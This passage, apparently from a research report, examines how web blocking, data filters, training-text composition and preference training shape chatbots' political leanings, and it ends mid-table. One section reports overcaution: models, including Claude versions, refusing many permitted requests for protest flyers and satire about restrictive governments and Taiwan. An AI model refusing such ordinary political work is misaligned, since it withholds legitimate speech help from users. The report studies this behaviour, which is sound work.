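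Blocking may have a quicker effect on chatbots that search the web while answering. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tracked 8,082 news and media sites and found that blocks on search and retrieval crawlers shifted the sources available to ChatGPT and Perplexity to the right politically, while Gemini's hardly changed. Because those crawlers fetch pages for live answers, the finding applies only to what a chatbot can look up, not to what it learned in training.

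Publishers can also sell AI companies the text they block crawlers from collecting. The Media Research Center argues that these sales restore a left-wing bias. According to NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin*, it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies for "contracting almost exclusively with ideologically aligned media outlets". Publishers' robots.txt files cast some doubt on "almost exclusively". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers but block other crawlers, which they attribute to licensing deals. The list includes The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post as well as The Washington Post and Le Monde. PSG Consulting counts about a dozen major public deals covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. Neither side has shown how much text the deals supply or how heavily developers weight it.

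### Word blocklists and site blacklists

After collecting text, developers filter it, most simply with a list of forbidden words. Dodge and colleagues documented how one such list worked in C4, a collection that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Software first removed broken lines, very short pages and pages that did not seem to be in English. It then deleted every page containing even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The software ignored context, so it deleted a page in which a doctor used a listed word just as it deleted pornography.

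Filtering with the word list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 per cent. Those pages held 21 per cent of the text, so they were on average more than three times as long as the pages that remained. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

To see what the list had deleted, Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also estimated each page's dialect with an existing model built from tweets and census data. The list had deleted 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned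 "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

If these losses have a political direction, it is hardly the one that critics of "woke AI" describe. But a text's dialect or subject does not establish its political viewpoint. A sermon against same-sex marriage and a campaigner's guide to it can both contain the listed word "sex", and Dodge and colleagues did not count how many pages of each kind the list removed.

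A site blacklist removes whole websites, regardless of what their individual pages contain. The developers of the Falcon language model used one, compiled partly by software, for their RefinedWeb dataset. Of all the filters, a blacklist is the easiest way for a developer to deliberately exclude a political outlet, since it takes only one entry. It is also the easiest to audit if the developer publishes the list.

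### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained to recognise abusive text. Longpre and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API, which was trained on online comments that people had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. It scores each document from 0 to 1, and the software deletes every document that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer.

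In a version of C4 without the word-list filter, a toxicity threshold of 0.95 left 98 per cent of the data, while one of 0.3 left 61 per cent. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by present standards, on collections filtered in different ways. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic language, and most of their scores on unrelated question-answering tasks fell.

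This kind of filter might remove more text from the right. Levin conjectured that slurs and ordinary conservative subjects appear side by side on far-right forums, and a classifier that discards the slurs would discard the rest of the page too. The filter might instead remove more from the left, because writing about racism often quotes racist language, and classifiers are known to flag some neutral text. Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity, quality and personal information, but not politics, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

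### "Quality" classifiers

A quality classifier scores text by how closely it resembles examples chosen as good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple statistical model to distinguish text it considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had upvoted) from a random sample of Common Crawl, based on words and short phrases. OpenAI then used the model to score the rest of Common Crawl and tended to keep pages that looked more like the good examples. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced GPT-3 both by selecting pages for its training data and by helping set the standard for filtering other pages.

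Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Because American cities vote more Democratic than rural areas, a filter with no political purpose could plausibly acquire a political slant this way, but this is a conjecture, since the study compared places rather than opinions. Political topics scored high, with opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points above pieces about food. The scores also did not match the factual reliability of news sources, which weakens the defence that a quality filter merely removes misinformation.

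Quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers measure different things. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones, partly because books combine careful editing with swearing and sex. Filtering for quality improved their models' answers on most subjects but also made the models more likely to produce toxic text.

### Seven filters on the same text

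These early studies each examined one or two filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, then ran seven filters on the same samples of an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found the names of real people, looked up each person's sex and origin in a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western ones.

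| Mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list from HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
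| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers affected mentions of women most, partly because many of the deleted mentions of Western women were of pornographic actors. The quality filters removed far more text and affected mentions of men most. Using both kinds of filter does not necessarily produce balance, because they remove different sentences for different reasons.

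The quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia-based one deleted 15 per cent of all sentences but left more than 90 per cent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. (The paper gives both 90.5 and 93.5 per cent.) Deleting 15 per cent of sentences at random would have left about 85 per cent of the harmful ones, so this filter did worse than chance. The OpenWebText version deleted 45 per cent of sentences and left 69.3 per cent of the harmful ones, while random deletion would have left 55 per cent.

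Even filters with the same stated purpose flagged different text. Of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged as harmful, profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent, so two companies that both promise to remove toxic text may be removing largely different material. The HateBase list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which suggests that it caught a good deal of history and biography.

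Outsiders cannot tell which filters developers used for the chatbots at the centre of the dispute, so they cannot check the claims of critics who blame the filters or companies that defend them. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of filtering for harmful content in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3. In its Gemini report, Google says only that it filtered according to its own policies.

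### How lopsided a filter would have to be

Researchers have shown that filters remove some groups' speech much more than others', but they have hardly measured whether filters remove one political side's views more than the other's.

Ceron and colleagues' sample of Dolma 3, the main pretraining collection for the open model OLMo 3, contained 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Suppose the web had held 1,000 of each and filtering alone produced the imbalance. If the filter deleted no left-leaning documents, it would have had to delete about 43.5 per cent of the right-leaning ones, leaving about 565 (1,000 ÷ 1.77). If it deleted 10 per cent of the left-leaning documents, it would have had to delete about 49 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

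The same calculation turns the gaps that researchers have measured between other groups into ratios:

| Pair of groups | Deletion rates | Ratio after filtering equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Left- and right-leaning documents (hypothetical) | 0% and 43.5% | 1.77 to 1 |
| White-aligned and African American English, C4 word list | 6.2% and 42% | 1.62 to 1 |
| Western women and Western men, OpenWebText quality filter | 33.1% and 44.6% | 1.21 to 1 |
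| Western men and Western women, C4 word list | 2.3% and 4.2% | 1.02 to 1 |

Most of the measured gaps are much smaller than the critics' argument requires, but the gap between dialects comes close, so a real filter can be nearly that lopsided. The effects of several milder filters could also add up. Two filters in a row, each deleting a quarter of the right-leaning documents that reached it and no left-leaning ones, would produce a ratio of 1.78 to 1.

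A low overall deletion rate doesn't rule out political bias in filtering either, because political writing is a small part of these collections. In the Dolma 3 sample of 473,837 documents, there were 7,936 fewer right-leaning documents than left-leaning ones, a gap of less than 2 per cent of the total. A filter that deleted only enough right-leaning documents to create that gap would have a very low deletion rate. But it would have to be implausibly precise, since real filters mostly delete pornography, junk pages and other non-political text.

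The illustration's weakest assumption is that the left and right start with equal amounts of text, since people on the left may have written more of the web. Ceron and colleagues also found similar policy positions in collections that different teams had filtered differently, which is some evidence that the choice of filter matters less than the web text being filtered.

Researchers could directly test whether the word-list filter changes the political balance of C4, because Dodge and colleagues published the dataset both with and without the filter. They could classify the political leaning of documents in each version and compare the ratios. Only the companies that built GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2 have the text needed to run the same test for those models.

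## The political content of training text and its effect on models

Ceron and colleagues classified about 1.4 million documents from six training collections and found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Dolma 3. They then compared the text with the political answers of models trained on it. If training text leans left and models follow it, a chatbot could lean left before any rater scores its answers.

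### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The researchers needed models whose developers had published their training data, which ruled out ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families with no training collections in common. Only OLMo 3 also came with post-training data, including example answers and preferences between answers.

Dolma 3 alone is four terabytes, so the researchers drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others, except the preference set, which was small enough to process whole. They left out code, mathematics and text not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each remaining document left, right or neutral, with "neutral" covering recipes as well as balanced political writing. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the researchers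 used the left or right label. If the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's label.

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
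| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference set | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

All six collections lean left, but political documents make up only about 5.4 per cent of the pretraining samples and 2.5 per cent of the post-training ones. The example answers have the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text because only 523 of their 144,927 documents lean right. They also have a smaller share of left-leaning text than any of the pretraining collections.

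The classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled, it identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma, it identified 89 and 81 per cent respectively. If the first pair of rates held throughout Dolma 3, the corrected ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25 (1.77 × 0.75 ÷ 0.59). With the second pair, it would be about 1.94. A left-leaning classifier that mistook left-wing writing for the middle ground would miss left-leaning documents, as this one did, and so would understate the imbalance rather than exaggerate it.

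A more serious concern is that the classifier sometimes labels neutral text as political. It did so for 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because only 6 per cent of the Dolma 3 sample received a political label. But neutral pages are so numerous that wrongly labelling 1 per cent of them as left-leaning would account for about 4,450 documents, a quarter of the left-leaning total. Neither test set can be used to measure the error rate on web pages, since one contains only news and the other contains no neutral documents. The classifier's instructions also gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

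As a check, the researchers counted documents from 94 of the most-visited American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of them in the three collections that record web addresses. This check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as political, and because 74 of the 94 outlets leaned left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would still have been 79 per cent.

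### Comparing the text with models' answers

Ceron and colleagues compared documents with models on eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The stance score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. It ranges from −1, if every document with a position is against the policy, to 1, if every one is in favour. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, giving a score of 0.59.

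The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers combined six wordings of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They scored the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1. Answers to political quizzes are known to depend on wording, and using several wordings reduces this problem, but the models still had to agree or disagree with each statement.

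The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that a model's positions rise and fall exactly in step with the text's from issue to issue, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and collections. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and only 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The last result was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

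Each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the estimates are imprecise. For Falcon 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairs also involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are hardly independent. A model that leaned twice as far as its training text on every issue would still have a correlation of 1, so the correlation cannot show whether training weakened or exaggerated the text's lean.

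Above all, the 0.88 correlation does not establish cause, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The four pretraining collections have such similar stances that a model's answers would probably match text it had never seen almost as well as its own training text. The correlation is consistent with models learning their politics from pretraining, but some other influence could be pushing them in the same direction.

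### Similar stances despite different filtering

The stance scores of RefinedWeb and The Pile, calculated from the researchers' document counts, show how alike two separately built collections can be:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
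| Restrictions on migration | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restraint in public spending | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The average correlation between pairs of pretraining collections was 0.96, even though different teams had chosen and filtered the text. This is evidence against the critics' claim that developers' filters caused the leftward lean. Ceron and colleagues also describe RefinedWeb and The Pile as the least curated of the four collections, yet these have the highest ratios of left- to right-leaning documents (2.27 and 2.55). Dolmino 3, which was more heavily filtered, has the lowest (1.66). If filters had mainly removed right-leaning text, the more heavily filtered collections should have had the higher ratios.

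However, the collections also differ in age and sources, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of filtering. If all the teams used filters with the same political slant, their collections would still resemble one another. The comparison also cannot test the claim about platforms, because a post that Twitter deleted before anyone copied it would be missing from all four collections.

The lean also varies by issue. Text about the environment, minority rights and markets leaned clearly left, but text about migration was nearly balanced. In RefinedWeb, 234 documents favored tighter restrictions and 280 opposed them. The example answers used in OLMo 3's post-training took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, including migration. Post-training may therefore influence a chatbot's views on immigration more than its views on the environment.

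### Supreme Court cases and partisan retraining

A model could resemble its training text simply because both resemble public opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a survey of Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats agreed.

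The researchers put the same questions to eight models. They also searched five public training collections for documents about each case and had the model Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the ruling. Two versions of the first OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their own pretraining collection, at 0.57 and 0.63. These two models and GPT-4o matched three of the collections significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a collection similar to its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance.

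This is some evidence that models are not just copying Democratic voters, but it is correlational. Keyword searches can also miss relevant text, and the search for a case about lethal injection found only 206 documents in Dolma. The limits of such correlations are especially clear with GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, and GPT-4o's answers matched public collections that it may never have used.

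Changing a model's training text and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence of cause. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that were already old at the time. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit, making six sets, and removed hateful passages. They continued pretraining separate copies of each model, each on one set, and retested them on the Political Compass.

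Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text generally moved them right. RoBERTa changed most after training on left-wing Reddit posts, going from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 to 10. Most other shifts were small, and training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. The experiment showed that partisan text can change a model's politics even without slurs or abuse, but not how far partisan text in a ratio of 1.77 to 1, mixed into a much larger collection, would move a modern chatbot.

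Feng and colleagues also turned their retrained RoBERTa models into hate-speech detectors. The models trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at recognising hatred of white people. Most of the gaps were no more than a point or two, but a developer who used such a detector to filter training data could pass its political lean on to the model trained on that data.

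### Chinese state media in training data

State censorship is a useful test case because the control is deliberate and well documented. If political control of published text can affect a chatbot anywhere, it should do so in Chinese. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that matched these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, contained a match, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with a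 match ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

Commercial models had probably learned from state-coordinated media too. When the researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from such media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

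In the third study, an experiment, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese about China's government, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

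The remaining studies tested commercial chatbots for the same pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time. Real users' questions produced a similar difference in other GPT and Claude models. The models were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free, in a comparison of 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language.

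Together, the six studies make a good case that control over publishing can affect a model even when its developer has no such aim. No single study settles the matter, as Waight and colleagues admit, and they do not know how closely their retraining resembles what companies do. They also found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots, according to the Associated Press. Language is not the only influence, either. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), a bilingual comparison, found that a model's country of origin predicted its bias on US-related governance and foreign policy better than language did.

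The studies give much weaker support to the critics' claim about American platforms, because the retraining experiment tested only the text that the Chinese state added, not the criticism it removed. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language with little other training data. In Uyghur, an extreme case, state media supplies up to 17.8 per cent of the web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). English has far more text from far more sources, so deletions by a few platforms should have less effect.

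### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

Models can also reflect censorship when the user writes in English. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study of restrictive leaders that the Associated Press covered in July 2026. The Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

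On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers that the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
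|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board could not determine the cause. Censored training text alone is unlikely to explain it, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved so differently even though Google presumably trained both on much the same web text. A difference in post-training is more plausible. The Board suspects that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences and that later training explains the more consistent behaviour.

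Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about its authorities, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The model cannot have been applying Taiwanese law. It may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

When the models gave yes-or-no opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones, a pattern that state propaganda would be unlikely to teach them. But they were also less likely to identify good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. In 57 per cent of the answers that advised against such protests, the model's reasoning mentioned risk. Accurate news reports about arrests could produce that caution, so a chatbot can discourage protest, as a censor would want, even if no censor influenced its training data. In *Chilling Political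 Dissent* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert treats the refusals as a real problem, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's concern that AI companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons, which he considers speculative.

### Why web text might lean left without a censor

Part of the explanation may be who writes for the web. Reddit, whose users helped select the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3, had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives in 2016. Most of the popular American news sites in Ceron and colleagues' sample also leaned left. A crawler that copied these sites without a political filter would collect more left-leaning than right-leaning news.

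Whether training text comes from books or the web may also matter. Feng and colleagues found that BERT and related early models, which learned partly from books, were more socially conservative than the GPT models, which learned more from the web. They suggest this is because modern web text is more liberal than older books. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two families also differ in design and some of the GPT models had undergone post-training.

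People on the left and right also write about different subjects. Ceron and colleagues found a large overlap, but racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality were more typical of left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity, gun laws and net neutrality of right-leaning ones. In RefinedWeb, five times as many documents took a position on civil rights and minority protections as on migration. Of the 2,685 documents that took a position on civil rights and minority protections, 76 per cent were in favour. People who care enough about minority rights to write about them may mostly want to expand them. If so, the text would lean left even if the public were evenly divided.

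Institutions that publish a lot of free text also have an advantage. Waight and colleagues note that governments give their material away while many producers of high-quality writing restrict access to theirs. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public-health bodies can influence models in the same way as state media. Universities and charities may have a similar influence on subjects such as climate change and equality, but Ceron and colleagues did not count documents by type of institution. Copying increases the advantage. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told the Associated Press that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

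Some of the lean may come from where the centre was set, as it can with the quizzes. The classifier's instructions defined left and right by the positions of American Democrats and Republicans, but people all over the world write in English. Indian politics under Narendra Modi, for example, was a common topic in The Pile.

The scores for individual issues allow a rough comparison of these explanations with the critics' account. If platform deletions caused most of the lean, it should be strongest on the subjects platforms policed most and weak on those they mostly left alone. But text about migration was almost balanced, even though platforms removed many posts about immigrants as hate speech. The text leaned strongly left on deregulation and spending cuts, where platforms had little reason to delete arguments in favor. The left lean on minority rights fits either account, since platforms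 policed that subject heavily.

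## How training on human preferences changes political answers

Ceron and colleagues found that training text leans left and that models lean the same way. But the public uses chatbots that have gone through post-training, and in the third step of their argument, critics blame the raters at that stage.

### From guidelines to behaviour

A company begins by writing down how it wants the model to behave. Under guidelines OpenAI published in February 2023, a chatbot asked about a subject such as racism should offer other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad", as Kopytoff (2023) reported in Fortune. In May 2024 OpenAI released the first draft of the Model Spec, a longer rulebook meant partly to guide researchers and data labellers, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024). In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that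 its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One reason for the gap is that raters have to turn the rules into training data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Any two contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs. The researchers say the method fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the contractors and OpenAI's own staff.

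Two answers to the prompt "Abortion access in America should be..." illustrate how a preference becomes behaviour. Answer A calls access "a right, not a privilege" and criticises the lack of providers in most counties. Answer B calls the topic complex and gives arguments for and against. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, obtained these answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, but the ratings that follow are invented.

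Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer B. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

For a probability of 0.8, the gap between the scores must be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. The company then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. In simple form, training maximises the average of

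r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), so the odds of B against A grow by a factor of e^((r_B − r_A)/β). If the starting model wrote B one time in ten, a β of 1 would multiply the odds by 4 and raise B's share to 31 per cent. With a weaker penalty, a β of 0.25, the odds would grow 256-fold and B's share would reach 97 per cent. An 80 per cent majority among raters would have become near-unanimity in the chatbot.

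The same arithmetic applies to a slight political preference. Suppose the model is equally likely to write an essay for or against abortion access, and 55 of 100 raters prefer the one in favour. With a β of 0.1, the fully trained model would write that essay 88 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this maximum, but the result can be lopsided even if no rater holds extreme views.

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name, trains the model directly on the pairs. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. With either method, the model learns little about politics from a pair if both answers take the same side.

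### Example answers and preference pairs

For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked them 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o labelled each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The example answers changed the models quickly. When the researchers trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutral replies rose by only 1 point and pro-immigration replies by 15. The researchers attribute WildChat's effect to the neutral, refusal-style replies that GPT-3.5 often gave. If so, one company's decisions about how its chatbot answers can affect another company's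 model when that model is trained on the chatbot's saved conversations.

Preference pairs from a standard public dataset changed political answers less, and the researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets often took almost the same stance. They call the changes minimal, which understates some of their results. One training method raised the share of replies supporting action on climate change by 27 points, while direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it by 1.

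These results make it less clear that raters are responsible for a chatbot's politics. The example answers used in training may have more influence than raters' choices between two replies, and another chatbot may have written those examples.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how far a political imbalance in post-training data carries over into a model's answers. They took 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and built eleven training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They then trained three base models on each set in five ways.

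Every training method exaggerated the political imbalance in the data on the questions covered in training. When a modest majority of the training examples favored Democrats, a larger majority of the model's answers did too, and the same happened with Republican majorities. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions that the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

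Some training methods corrected a political lean more easily than others. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the parties, restored balance even in models that had learned only one side. Training on evenly split preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) left the models close to where they had started, and correcting an extreme lean required a clear majority of pairs favoring the other side. A company that collects balanced ratings could therefore still release a slanted chatbot if its example answers were slanted.

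This is the best causal evidence for the mechanism in the critics' third step, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in commercial chatbots. Liu and colleagues trained only on questions that divide the parties, whereas only a small fraction of OLMo 3's post-training documents leaned left or right.

### Whose opinions the early chatbots matched

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of the American public. They compared the probability each model assigned to an answer with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who had chosen it.

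The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and everyone in a group answers "a great deal" while the model answers "a fair amount", the next option. The model is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

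| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model matched moderates best, while the later model matched liberals best. But the later model matched every group, including liberals, less closely than the base model did. It typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, and no large group of people is so uniform. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with more than 99 per cent probability, which Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature of liberal opinion. One would expect such near-certainty from the reward arithmetic when a majority preference is combined with a weak penalty.

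The liberal, educated groups that the OpenAI models matched resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated. This suggests, but does not prove, that raters passed on their politics. OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated its commercial models. Almost none of the InstructGPT contractors were over 65, and the trained models matched older Americans poorly, but so did the base models, which weren't trained on human ratings. Feedback training also didn't always produce the shift, since AI21's feedback-trained model still matched moderates best. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

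### Seven models on disputes between countries

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing base and chat versions from the same model families. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and came from seven families, three from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

Each test described an incident between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel any habit of choosing the first option. They started with 79 scenarios and kept the 31 in which models usually gave consistent answers to the two opposite questions.

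Favour towards China was measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing China. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Chinese family | Base model | Chat version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
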